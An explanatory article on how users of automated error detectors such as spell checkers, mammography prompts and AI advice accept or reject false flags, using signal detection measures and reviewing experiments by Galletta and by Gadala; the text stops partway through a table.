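# How Users Catch False Alarms from an Automated Error Detector, and What This Does to Their Overall Error Rates

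## What an error detector does and what its user must decide

An automated error detector marks, or flags, items as likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include spell checkers, programs that place prompts on mammograms for a radiologist to inspect, alarm systems in industrial plants, and language models that comment on programmers' code. All of them flag some items that are correct, and a person who acts on one of these false flags may damage the item.

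Take a sentence that a writer has run through a spell checker, one that looks for misused words as well as for words that do not exist. The checker has flagged the words in bold:

> The **comittee** knew that the cuts would **affect** there staff.

The flag on *comittee* is true because the word is misspelled, while the flag on *affect* is false because the word is used correctly. The checker also failed to flag *there*, which should be *their*, so that error is a detector miss.

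The writer can correct the flagged misspelling by typing *committee*. If she ignores the flag or types *commitee*, the error remains. The flagged word *affect* is already correct, so she can leave it alone. If she changes it to *effect*, she introduces an error; if she changes it to *hurt*, the change is unnecessary but the sentence is still correct. The error at *there* is not flagged, so she will catch it only if she notices it while reading.

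Anyone who counts errors must choose a rule for cases like *commitee* and *hurt*. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, scored the edits in their spell-checker experiment in two ways. Under their "Correct Detection" rule, a user gets credit for trying to repair a wrong word, even if the repair fails, as when *ellicit* becomes *elicit* in a sentence that needs *illicit*. The score under their "Correct Result" rule depends only on whether the final word is right. A change from *preventive* to *preventative* is therefore a false positive under Correct Detection but not an error under Correct Result. The difference can be serious outside spelling. For example, a radiologist may correctly recall a patient with a mass in the right breast but report the problem in the left.

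### The detector's outcomes and the user's

Each word in the sentence is either wrong or right, and the checker either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes for the detector:

| | Word is wrong | Word is right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True flag (*comittee*) | False flag (*affect*) |
| Detector does not flag it | Detector miss (*there*) | Correct silence (the other seven words) |

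The user's decisions fall into four outcomes of their own, here scored by result:

| | Word was wrong at the start | Word was right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right word at the end | Corrected error | Intact item |
| Wrong word at the end | Remaining error | Spoiled item |

The total errors are the remaining errors plus the spoiled items, both counted from the user's table alone. Suppose the writer accepts both flags and checks nothing else. She corrects *comittee*, changes the correct *affect* to *effect*, and leaves the wrong *there*. The sentence had two errors before she began and still has two. A more careful writer could finish with none and a careless one with three, even though the detector's outcomes would be the same.

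For this reason Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, treats the tool and its user as one system in which both examine the same material and the user makes the final decision. The system can perform poorly even when the tool performs well. Gadala cites a study of computed tomography of the colon in which the software correctly prompted 89.5% of lesions, while the readers who used it detected on average 51% of polyps. Improving the detector alone can even make the system worse. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton give the example of a smoke alarm tuned to react to the faintest trace of smoke. It misses almost no fires, but its owners may learn to ignore it and then respond to fewer real fires than they would with a less sensitive alarm.

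### Rejecting a false flag is a separate task

To find an unmarked error, such as a misused *there*, a reader has to suspect the word without any prompt. When the detector flags a correct word, the user has to decide that the flag is wrong. Readers normally pass over correct words without making a decision, but a writer who sees a flag under a correctly used *affect* needs a reason to leave it alone, and that reason has to come from knowing how *affect* and *effect* differ.

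Gadala and colleagues use a distinction from Figueredo and Varnhagen between two reasons a writer may fail to correct a misspelling. The writer may not know the correct spelling (a knowledge deficit), or may know it but not notice the error (a processing deficit). A true flag largely removes the processing deficit because it draws attention to the word. Better noticing helps little with a false flag, because the user is already looking at the flagged word and must judge that nothing is wrong with it. Users can therefore be good at correcting errors without being good at rejecting false flags. In the experiment by Gadala and colleagues, people who spelled better from dictation corrected more misspellings but were no better at avoiding false positives.

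Alarm researchers similarly distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is refraining from action when there is no alarm. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products into faulty and intact ones by the length of bars in a picture. A red cue advised them to sort a product out, and a green cue advised them to let it pass. The experimenters measured compliance by how much more ready a participant was to reject a product under a red cue than when working unaided, and reliance by how much less ready they were under a green cue. False flags cause errors through compliance and detector misses cause them through reliance, so a score that combines the two can't be used to tell which one led to a user's errors.

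### Precision and rare errors

How often a user has to overrule the detector depends on its precision (also called positive predictive value), the share of its flags that mark real errors. When errors are rare, a detector that is right about nearly every item can still have low precision, though many people expect it to be high.

Consider a report of 1,000 words with 10 misspellings. A checker flags 90% of the wrong words and only 2% of the right ones. It produces 9 true flags, and, because there are 990 correct words, about 20 false ones. Precision is 9 out of 29, or 31%. Give the same checker a much worse text with 100 misspellings, and it produces 90 true flags and 18 false ones, for a precision of 83%. The checker has not changed. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are wrong (the base rate), *h* the share of wrong items that the detector flags and *f* the share of right items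 that it flags, then

precision = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Even far better detectors give mostly false alarms when the events they look for are rare. Gadala repeats an example from Parasuraman and colleagues in which an alarm catches 99% of dangerous events and goes off in 1% of harmless ones. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 11 is true. Gadala also reports a breast-screening calculation by Khoo and colleagues for 6,050 healthy women and 62 cancers. If a program prompts 84% of the cancers and places 1.59 false prompts per case, readers must dismiss about 180 false prompts for every true one. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reaches a similar conclusion about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how well such a system can perform, because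 the rate needed for trustworthy alarms may be too low to achieve.

Base rates also matter when interpreting experiments. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's task were faulty, and the better of their two alarm systems had a precision of 90%. If one product in 100 were faulty, the same system would have a precision of about 8%. Flags may therefore be correct far more often in a short laboratory session with many errors than they are at work.

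### The alerting threshold

Most detectors could be set to flag fewer items. The detector computes something like a probability that an item is wrong and flags the item when that value passes a set level, called the alerting threshold. A sensitive setting, which has a low threshold, catches more errors but also flags more correct items than a specific setting, which has a high one. In the 1,000-word report, a specific setting might flag 60% of the wrong words and 0.2% of the right ones. That gives 6 true flags and 2 false ones, a precision of 75%, but the detector misses 4 errors, compared with one at the sensitive setting.

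Wiczorek and Meyer note that designers in industry, aviation and health care usually follow a fail-safe approach and set alarm thresholds very low, because a missed event can be a catastrophe. Most of the resulting alarms are false. Some products let the buyer choose the settings, such as a breast-cancer detection program with nine combinations that Gadala and colleagues mention. In face recognition, the threshold is the similarity score above which the software declares that two photographs show the same person. Operators set it according to the level of security they want, and human reviewers then check the declared matches, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*.

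### Measuring how well a user tells true flags from false ones

Two numbers describe what a user does with flags. Let H be the share of true flags that the user accepts, and F the share of false flags that the user accepts. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers separate signals from noise, turns them into a measure of discrimination and a measure of general readiness to accept:

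d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) about −0.84. Behind the formulas lies a simple picture. Every flagged item gives the user some impression of wrongness. The impressions from real errors form one bell curve, those from correct items form another of equal width, and the curves overlap. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the point beyond which the user accepts the flag, measured from midway between the peaks. A negative c means that the user accepts readily, a positive c that the user tends to reject. (A detector on a "sensitive" setting has a low threshold, which says nothing about its d′.)

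*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed this framework for people who oversee AI systems and must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The framework applies directly to an error detector's flags.

Suppose three users, Ana, Ben and Carla, each face 20 true and 20 false flags. Ana and Ben both accept 90% of the true ones. Ana accepts 20% of the false flags and Ben 80%. Carla ignores every flag. If every accepted true flag leads to a proper correction and every accepted false flag to a spoiled word, the results are:

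| User | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | d′ | c | Remaining errors + spoiled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Ben | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 2 + 16 = 18 |
| Carla | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 20 + 0 = 20 |

Counting only corrected errors makes Ana and Ben look equal. Carla comes first, with a perfect score, if only rejected false alarms count, even though she hasn't distinguished any true flags from false ones and her final text is the worst. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite problem in tests where candidates check a draft written by AI. Scoring only the errors caught rewards candidates who suspect everything, so the examiner also has to score the correct statements they leave alone.

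Carla's d′ can't be calculated directly because z(0) is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the log-linear correction, which adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of flags. Carla's H and F both become 0.5/21, so her d′ is 0. The same correction would lower Ana's d′ slightly, to about 2.0. When the numbers of true and false flags differ, the correction can give a nonzero d′ to a user who showed no discrimination. For example, a user who ignored all of 9 true and 20 false flags would receive a d′ of about 0.3. Edakoth and colleagues faced the problem with 801 reviewers who each judged only 12 pairs of faces, and computed d′ for the pooled responses rather than for each person.

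Accuracy can also hide a user's bias towards accepting or rejecting flags. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this its main argument against judging AI assistance by accuracy and agreement alone. For example, one user might accept 18 of 20 true flags and 8 of 20 false ones, while another accepts 12 true flags and 2 false ones. Both decide 30 of 40 flags correctly, and both have a d′ of about 1.5. But the first user, with a c of −0.5, spoils 8 correct words and leaves 2 errors uncorrected, while the second, with a c of +0.5, spoils 2 and leaves 8.

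Which criterion is better depends on precision and on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule: accept when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from an error as from a correct item, where

β* = [Pr(correct) / Pr(error)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

A user reviewing flags should use the probabilities among the flagged items. If the stakes are equal and precision is one half, β* is 1. If only one flag in 11 is true, β* rises to 10, and the user should demand strong evidence before changing anything. If, at that precision, catching an error matters ten times as much as keeping a correct item intact, β* falls back to 1.

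People's choices do not reliably match this rule. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people received recommendations from an AI system, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake videos. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but accepted only 34% of the correct advice. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, no better than Ben's, and a c of about +0.6. The contradicting advice was right more often than wrong (21% of all cases against 13%), so people would have settled more of the disagreements correctly by accepting all of it. Advice on a whole case differs from a flag on a word, but the example shows that a high rejection rate for wrong advice can come mostly from a reluctance to accept any advice.

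### Automation bias

Ben might have spoiled some words even without the detector, since a writer who confuses *affect* with *effect* might change the word unprompted. Automation bias, in Gadala's broad sense, covers errors that people make with an automated aid and would not have made without it. Two long-established types are errors of omission, in which the user overlooks something because the tool did not mark it, and errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice. Spoiling *affect* because the detector flagged it is an error of commission.

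Other definitions are narrower. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, by which it means people's tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. Gadala objects to building a single cause into the definition. A user worn down by false flags may dismiss a correct flag on an error she would have found unaided. The false alarms have then led her to leave an error uncorrected because she relied on the tool too little, rather than too much.

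Applying the broad definition requires comparing aided with unaided work, and an overall average can hide a drop in accuracy on some cases. Gadala cites a study by Tsai and colleagues of people reading electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Computer interpretation raised the share of findings they read correctly from 48.9% to 55.4%. When the computer was wrong, however, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

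## What makes a user accept or reject a single flag

In the electrocardiogram study by Tsai and colleagues, wrong advice caused a net loss of about one in six of readers' correct findings. Gadala's thesis contains a model, worked out word by word for a spell checker, of why a user accepts some flags and not others. The model starts with what the user knows about the flagged word, regardless of what she thinks of the checker.

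### A model based on what the reader knows

For each word, Gadala asks whether the reader knows the correct spelling, is unsure of it, or does not know it, and whether the reader would have stopped at the word without a checker. The checker in the model marks words but suggests no replacements.

Writers fail to notice many errors that they could correct. The thesis describes an experiment in which Figueredo and Varnhagen gave people an unmarked copy of an essay and then a copy with every error marked. In the unmarked copy, average spellers missed a third of the errors that they later corrected in the marked one. Some of those corrections may have been guesses, since marking a word that has only one plausible alternative reveals the answer.

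For a word that the reader would have stopped at anyway, Gadala expects the following:

| The reader | True flag | Detector miss | False flag | Correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the word | Corrects it, as she would unaided | Corrects it, as she would unaided | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Is unsure | Corrects it; unaided, she might have left it | Leaves it; unaided, she might have corrected it | Changes it; unaided, she might have left it | Leaves it; unaided, she might have changed it |
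| Does not know the word | Changes it, but may choose another wrong spelling | Leaves it, as she would unaided | May change it by guessing; unaided, she would leave it | Leaves it, as she would unaided |

An unsure user also treats the absence of a flag as evidence. If she hesitates over *stationery* and sees no flag, she concludes that the word is right. This keeps her from changing the word when it is correct, but also reassures her when it is wrong.

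If the reader would have passed over the word on her own, the checker changes nothing when it leaves the word unflagged, whether or not the word is wrong. A true flag helps most in this case. Gadala puts the chance of a correction at about 0% without the checker, rising to close to 100% with it if the reader knows the word, or about 50% if she has to guess.

The thesis gives similar figures for false flags, which are rough expectations, not measurements. When the reader has already noticed the word, a false flag raises the chance of a wrong change from about 50% to nearly 100% if she is unsure of the word, and from 0% to about 50% if she does not know it. When she would otherwise have read past the word, the chance starts at 0% in both cases. The model therefore implies that false flags do the most harm when the reader is unsure of a word but would have read past it.

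### Where skill stops protecting

A false flag on *accessory* does no harm to a good speller who is certain of the double letters, but it may lead a weaker speller to drop one. If the checker wrongly flags *Czechoslovakia*, which the good speller half remembers and the weaker one doesn't know, the good speller will almost certainly change it, according to Gadala's figures. The weaker speller, who has no other spelling in mind, will leave it alone about half the time.

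The effect on a whole text depends on how many flagged words fall into each state. The table below applies Gadala's figures to 20 false flags, with invented numbers for what each speller knows:

| | Knows | Unsure | Does not know | Expected wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good speller, easy text | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Weaker speller, easy text | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| Good speller, hard text | 2 | 14 | 4 | 14 + 2 = 16 |
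| Weaker speller, hard text | 0 | 4 | 16 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

Good spellers do better than weaker spellers on easy text because they are certain of more words. On hard text, the weaker spellers do better. Good spellers become unsure of the words, while weaker spellers, who were already unsure on the easy text, don't know them at all.

This reversal depends entirely on the 50% figure for unknown words. If people changed every unknown word that the checker flagged, the weaker speller could never do better than the stronger one. Gadala uses the reversal to explain why better spellers spoiled slightly more words than weaker ones in the difficult passages of the thesis's experiment. But ability had no significant effect on spoiled words in those passages, so the result is weak evidence for the reversal.

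The model also holds each reaction constant over time. In the model, false flags neither distract the reader from true ones nor make her take them less seriously. The main assumption, though, is that a reader who knows a word never accepts a false flag on it.

### Can a flag sway someone who knows the answer?

Some evidence from experts supports the assumption. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* found that practising radiographers with clinical and academic training in interpreting images indicated that the AI's feedback would change their minds in only two instances, about 1%. But this was their own account of what they would do. In another radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy generally fell after they saw the AI's heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, and rose again when they saw the AI's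 diagnosis and its stated confidence. A heatmap is rather like a flag without a suggested correction, because it marks a place and leaves the viewer to work out what is wrong there.

Users' resistance to an AI's answer seems to grow gradually with their confidence in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, drawn from 27 participants. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. At that rate, someone with an even chance of switching at the lowest confidence would have about a 10% chance at the highest.

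Questions on which the AI is nearly always wrong are a harder test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the last of their five experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Participants without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, while those who saw the AI's answers got only 7% right, a net loss of about three-quarters of the correct answers.

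That does not necessarily refute the assumption, because people can answer correctly without being certain. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, so many of their correct answers were probably hunches or half-memories. Under the model, people would give way on those answers. To test the assumption directly, an experimenter would have to establish which words each person knows for certain and then place false flags on them. The dictation in Gadala's experiment measured spelling in general, and the analysis did not separate the flagged words each participant knew from those they didn't.

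The film questions give more evidence about items that people do not know. In the first two experiments, where consulting the AI was optional, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without it, and 6% and 3% with it. Gadala's figure of 50% for unknown words is therefore probably too low for a detector that also proposes a correction, because the user no longer has to think of one.

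People also seem to ask for advice when they feel unsure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In half of the trials, the AI's answer appeared only on request, and participants requested it in about 27% of those. When the AI was wrong, participants did best on the pairs where they had not requested its answer. This fits the model, though the pairs they asked about may have been harder.

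On this evidence, users who are certain of a word do sometimes accept a false flag on it, but certainty makes this less likely. Two measures from signal detection theory help show how the rival explanations fit together. Knowledge of the words determines d′, which is how well a user can separate true flags from false ones. The detector's credibility, a wish to save effort and trust built up by earlier flags could all shift the criterion, which is the user's general readiness to accept flags. A shifted criterion changes many decisions about words the user is unsure of, but few about words the user is certain of.

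### The detector's credibility

Credibility here means how trustworthy and expert the detector seems. If it seems expert enough, a user may doubt her own memory of a word before she doubts the flag.

Changing people's beliefs about a detector changes what they accept. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they told participants different accuracy rates for a face-matching AI whose real accuracy stayed the same. Participants followed the AI more when they had been told a high rate than when they had been told a low one. The task and the AI were the same, so knowledge of the items cannot explain the difference. The same review reports that an AI's judgements influenced Fysh and Bindemann's participants even when they were told to ignore those judgements.

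The way advice is presented can also make it credible. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their first choice to the AI's. For participants with no experience of AI, written explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind, whether or not the AI was right. The credibility of a flag without an explanation depends on what the user already thinks of the detector.

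Users can accept false flags even when they have been warned that the detector makes mistakes. Gadala told participants that the checker had a limited vocabulary and might highlight correct words, partly to preserve their trust in a checker that made more mistakes than usual. Participants still changed some correct words to incorrect ones.

### Saving effort

Galletta and colleagues, who ran the earlier of the two spell-checker experiments, found that skilled writers overlooked more unflagged errors with the checker on. Gadala and colleagues report that Galletta's team attributed this to laziness or over-reliance, but they offer another explanation. A skilled writer who hesitates over a difficult word assumes it is correct if the checker doesn't flag it, while a weaker writer would have missed the error anyway. Both explanations predict the same errors, so only a record of what each writer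 knew or looked at could show which is right.

Laziness explains accepted false flags less well, at least when the checker offers no replacement. In Gadala's experiment, users who accepted a flag had to click the word, think of another spelling, type it and confirm the change, but they could reject a flag by doing nothing. When the detector offers a one-click correction, laziness favors accepting it, because that is quicker than looking the word up.

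Research on AI advice suggests that the effort needed to check advice affects whether users accept it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises studies in which explanations of the advice sometimes increased users' over-reliance on it, but reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone.

Paying people for accuracy also has an effect. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. This raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's answers automatically, but made no difference among people without AI, who stayed at 27%. When consulting the AI was optional and every question included a reminder of the payment, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

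People had evidently been following wrong advice on some questions they could have answered themselves. It is unclear whether payment made them work harder or only made them warier of the advice, because the experimenters did not record whether anyone checked it elsewhere. Even with money at stake, people who saw the AI's answers were right only half as often as people who did not see them.

### Trust after earlier flags

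A false flag on a word the user knows does no direct damage, but Gadala expects it to lower the user's trust in the checker. A true flag on an error the user recognizes should raise that trust. Either experience may then affect what the user does when the checker flags a word they are unsure of. The rough percentages don't account for this effect, although they would have to change as the user learned about the checker.

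Fysh and Bindemann gave participants feedback after each decision, and repeated experience of correct advice made them rely on it more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study in which Dratsch and colleagues had a supposed AI product rate the first 10 images correctly, to establish its credibility, and then give wrong ratings for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the product was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct ratings first, so the study can't show how much those ratings contributed to the drop.

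Direct experience of a system may matter more than a description of it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examined an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. Participants who considered themselves experts changed how readily they accepted its advice only after they had seen it decline. Before that, although they had read about the system, their acceptance rate differed from the control group's by a statistically insignificant 3.9 percentage points. There was no evidence that the AI's abstentions changed people's confidence in their own answers.

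Self-confidence also made no difference to how much participants relied on the system in Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment, which tested the idea that people weigh trust in a system against confidence in themselves and follow whichever is greater. Participants who trusted the alarm system more did rely on it more. They even used the weaker of the two systems, which had a d′ of 1.05, although the experimenters had designed the task so that people working alone would reach about 1.68, and feedback did not stop them. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat such a system as a team-mate and share the decisions with it, without working out which of them is better at the task.

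However, how much people say they trust a detector is a poor guide to what they will accept. The expert radiographers' trust did not correlate significantly with their readiness to change their minds. In Gadala's experiment, people who trusted spell checkers in general tended to trust the more sensitive of the two checkers less (correlation −0.30). Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites work in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust. Müller's own participants rated a simulated detector that highlighted people near railway tracks. Where those people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although the instructions had explained that the system could not take this into account.

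Trust may also help explain why good spellers accept false flags. Better spellers in Gadala's experiment trusted the sensitive checker more than the specific one. Gadala suggests that they had seen it catch difficult homophones, words that sound like the intended word, and so believed some of its false flags too. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not vary trust separately from the threshold. Many false flags can instead lead users to ignore the true ones.

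### Recognising an error and repairing it

A user who rightly accepts a flag may still get the correction wrong. Besides changing *ellicit* to *elicit*, Gadala's participants changed *cite* to *site* where the sentence needed *sight*. In the model, they correspond to the reader who does not know the word and guesses, since the flag marks the error but does not give the correction.

The change to *elicit* may make the error harder to find. A checker that looks only for non-existent words would flag *ellicit* but not *elicit*, and the writer could take the absence of a flag as confirmation that the word is right. Ordinary checkers do seem to be poor at catching such errors. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, a study of 64 college students, a spell checker reduced the spelling errors in the students' stories, but not the homophone errors.

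Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It*, cite a study by Li and colleagues in which learners of English used Criterion, a program that marks errors in essays and sometimes suggests corrections. For errors in articles such as *a* and *the*, the students successfully followed the program's suggestion in 37% of cases, tried but failed to correct the error in 12%, ignored it in 31%, and removed it by changing the content in 20%. About one in four attempts at direct repair therefore failed. Rewriting lets users get round an error they don't know how to fix, and Gadala's participants did this too. One replaced a misspelled *sergeant* with *agent*, which Gadala counted as a proper correction.

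Under the Correct Detection rule, users get credit for recognizing an error even if they don't fix it, while the Correct Result rule requires a successful repair. Correct Detection is the better measure of whether users believe false flags, because it counts even harmless changes, and Correct Result is the better measure of how those flags affect the text.

Both rules have problems in practice. Many of the harmless changes in Gadala's experiment only swapped an *s* for a *z*, as in *victimize*, and some passages had far more chances for this than others. Partly for that reason, the thesis analysed results by the final word. Total errors under the two rules were closely correlated (r = 0.95), so the choice of rule made little difference to who did well overall.

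Making the right decision for the wrong reason can matter more in medicine. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which 13.5% of decisions to recall a patient were based on features other than an actual cancer. Most studies would count such a recall as a success if the patient had cancer, even though a biopsy in the wrong place would probably miss it.

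## Whether verbal ability helps writers reject false flags

Galletta and colleagues expected skilled writers to overrule the mistakes of Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker, and weaker writers to accept them. In their experiment, published in 2005, both groups accepted false flags about equally often. Gadala and colleagues later used a different checker and a direct test of spelling, and found that better spellers wrongly changed about as many correct words as weaker spellers did. Both experiments were small, and the result of the later one depends on how ability is measured.

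### A business letter with fifteen planted items

Galletta's team asked 65 students at an American university, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduates, to edit a business letter in Word. The checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged.

With the students' permission, the researchers measured verbal ability using admissions test scores, from the SAT for undergraduates and the GMAT for graduates. They divided each group at its median, which gave 33 high scorers and 32 low scorers. For each kind of item, they counted the errors in the letter after editing, so a perfect score was zero. For the falsely flagged passages, these errors were correct text that students had made wrong.

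The press had already covered the research in 2003, when the team had results from 33 undergraduates, probably the same ones. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness* gives examples from the letter. Many of the unflagged errors were real words in the wrong place, such as *Web sight* and *please fined attached*. Some of the false flags were grammatical. In a sentence about a candidate named Bales, who "has proven himself in similar rolls", Word treated the surname as a plural and suggested *have*, but it did not flag *rolls*. The Daily Northwestern's *Pitt study fails MS Word grammar spell checker* (2003) reports that the program also suggested changing the correct plural *managers* to *manager's*.

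Accepting one false flag can also lead to another. Galletta's team gave the example of *Multiple regression was run*, where Word suggests *regressions*. If the writer accepts, Word then suggests changing *was* to *were*. The final sentence is grammatical but no longer means what the writer intended.

The results differed for the three kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
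| Errors that the checker flags | High scorers left far fewer | Both groups left fewer than without the checker, and about as few as each other |
| Correct passages that the checker flags | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups spoiled more, with no significant difference between them |
| Errors that the checker misses | High scorers left fewer | High scorers left about twice as many as without the checker, and did no better than low scorers |

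When the checker flagged real errors, it removed the low scorers' disadvantage. Gadala describes a similar result from Figueredo and Varnhagen, who had students revise essays with either a spell checker or a dictionary. Better spellers corrected more errors than weaker spellers only when they used the dictionary. Word suggests replacements, so a writer can often correct a flagged error by recognising the right word in a list.

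For false flags, only whether the checker was on had a significant effect. Verbal ability did not significantly affect how many passages people spoiled, or how much worse they did with the checker on. The pattern was the same for undergraduates and graduates. Gadala reads the results as showing that low scorers accepted slightly more false flags than high scorers.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of verbal ability. Only 37 people saw the false flags, and each saw just five. If the ability groups were evenly split, each had fewer than 20 people. A sample this small would probably not have shown a difference if high scorers accepted, on average, half a false flag fewer than low scorers.

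The measure of ability was also broad. The verbal SAT of the time tested vocabulary and reading rather than proofreading, so a student could score well and still hesitate over an apostrophe in *managers*. The experiment shows that false flags harmed people with high verbal scores, but it can't show how people who knew the relevant rule responded, because nobody tested whether participants knew it.

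### Why high scorers overlooked more unflagged errors

The detector's misses had a different effect, because high scorers started with an advantage in catching these errors and lost it. Galletta's team attributed the loss to over-reliance on the detector. Gadala and colleagues suggested that skilled writers hesitate over a difficult word, then assume it is right because the detector didn't flag it.

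The examples from the letter favour over-reliance as the explanation. A skilled writer might hesitate over *role-out*, another unflagged error, because *role* and *roll* are easy to confuse. But a high scorer who stopped at *please fined attached* would hardly need the checker to recognise the mistake. If high scorers left errors like that one in the letter, they had probably read it less carefully.

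Evidence from mammography favours the other explanation. Gadala and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which computer prompts helped less skilled readers more than skilled ones, mostly on the easier cancers. With prompts, only the more skilled readers became less likely to find difficult cancers. A skilled reader might notice something in these cases, feel unsure and dismiss it because there was no prompt.

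In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, a study of 64 college students, poor spellers said more often than good spellers that they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker. This seems to contradict the idea that skilled writers in particular become lazy, but these self-reports don't settle the question. Weaker writers miss many unflagged errors even when they try, so relaxing hurts their results less. Both groups could have relaxed equally in Galletta's experiment, with only the high scorers' results showing it.

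A master's thesis by Gray, which Gadala describes, compared the same people with and without a checker. They first worked unaided, then with a checker that made no mistakes, and finally with one that raised false flags and missed errors. Everyone did at least as well with the accurate checker as they had unaided. The imperfect checker helped weaker writers but made half of the stronger ones do worse. Because it always came straight after the accurate one, some of them may have trusted it more than they otherwise would have.

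Both explanations are probably right for some words. Over-reliance better explains simple errors like those in the letter, and uncertainty better explains errors on words that a good writer finds difficult.

### The figures in the newspapers

The best-known numbers from this research come from the 2003 news reports and not from the 2005 article. They give the average number of errors per student:

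| Verbal SAT score | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

On these figures, the checker more than tripled the skilled students' errors and left them barely better than the others. Galletta told The Daily Northwestern that this surprised him because he had expected the higher scorers to do significantly better with the software.

*Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor* (Galletta, Everard and colleagues, 2003) is the paper behind the newspaper reports. Its abstract describes 33 undergraduates and a text with 15 items, five of each kind. A student could therefore get at most 15 items wrong, yet the newspapers give average error counts of 16 and 17 with the checker on. The reporters must have been given a different count, perhaps one that included other changes the students made, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

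The abstract also doesn't match the newspapers' account. Galletta and colleagues predicted that the checker would generally improve performance, that skill in English would also improve it, and that the checker would help skilled students more than others. They wrote that the data supported all three predictions "in general". In the newspapers' figures, the checker made both groups perform worse and harmed the skilled students' performance most.

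The 2005 results are a better guide because they separate the three kinds of item. The checker helped with five items and hurt performance on the other ten. Its overall effect therefore depended on the mix of items the researchers chose, so a single total can mislead. If the 33 undergraduates were the same people, the newspaper figures are also not a second experiment that confirms the first.

### A direct test of spelling

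Gadala and colleagues measured spelling knowledge separately from editing. Their 47 participants, most of them students, listened to 30 words and typed them, replaying each word as often as they liked. The words came from a list by Fischer and colleagues with three levels of difficulty: words spelled roughly as they sound, such as *retort*; words that require a rule about doubling letters, such as *thinned*; and words with patterns that are rare in English, such as *bourgeois*. Scores ranged from 9 to 30 and averaged 21.3.

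The scores varied as a measure of spelling should. They were higher among people whose first language was English, people who had spoken English for longer and people who rated themselves as good spellers, and they also differed with how many books people read.

Each participant then edited four passages of about 650 words, on subjects such as rescuing a wet phone. They had up to six minutes for each of the two easy passages and nine for each of the two difficult ones. The misspellings were plausible, such as *disbeleive*, rather than typing errors. Everyone received an £8 voucher, and anyone who produced a text with no errors entered a draw for £50.

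The checker was simulated, so the researchers could decide exactly which words it flagged. Each person edited one easy and one difficult passage at a sensitive setting and one of each at a specific setting. The report lists the flags for each type of word, and adding them up shows what every participant faced:

| Passage and setting | True flags | False flags | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
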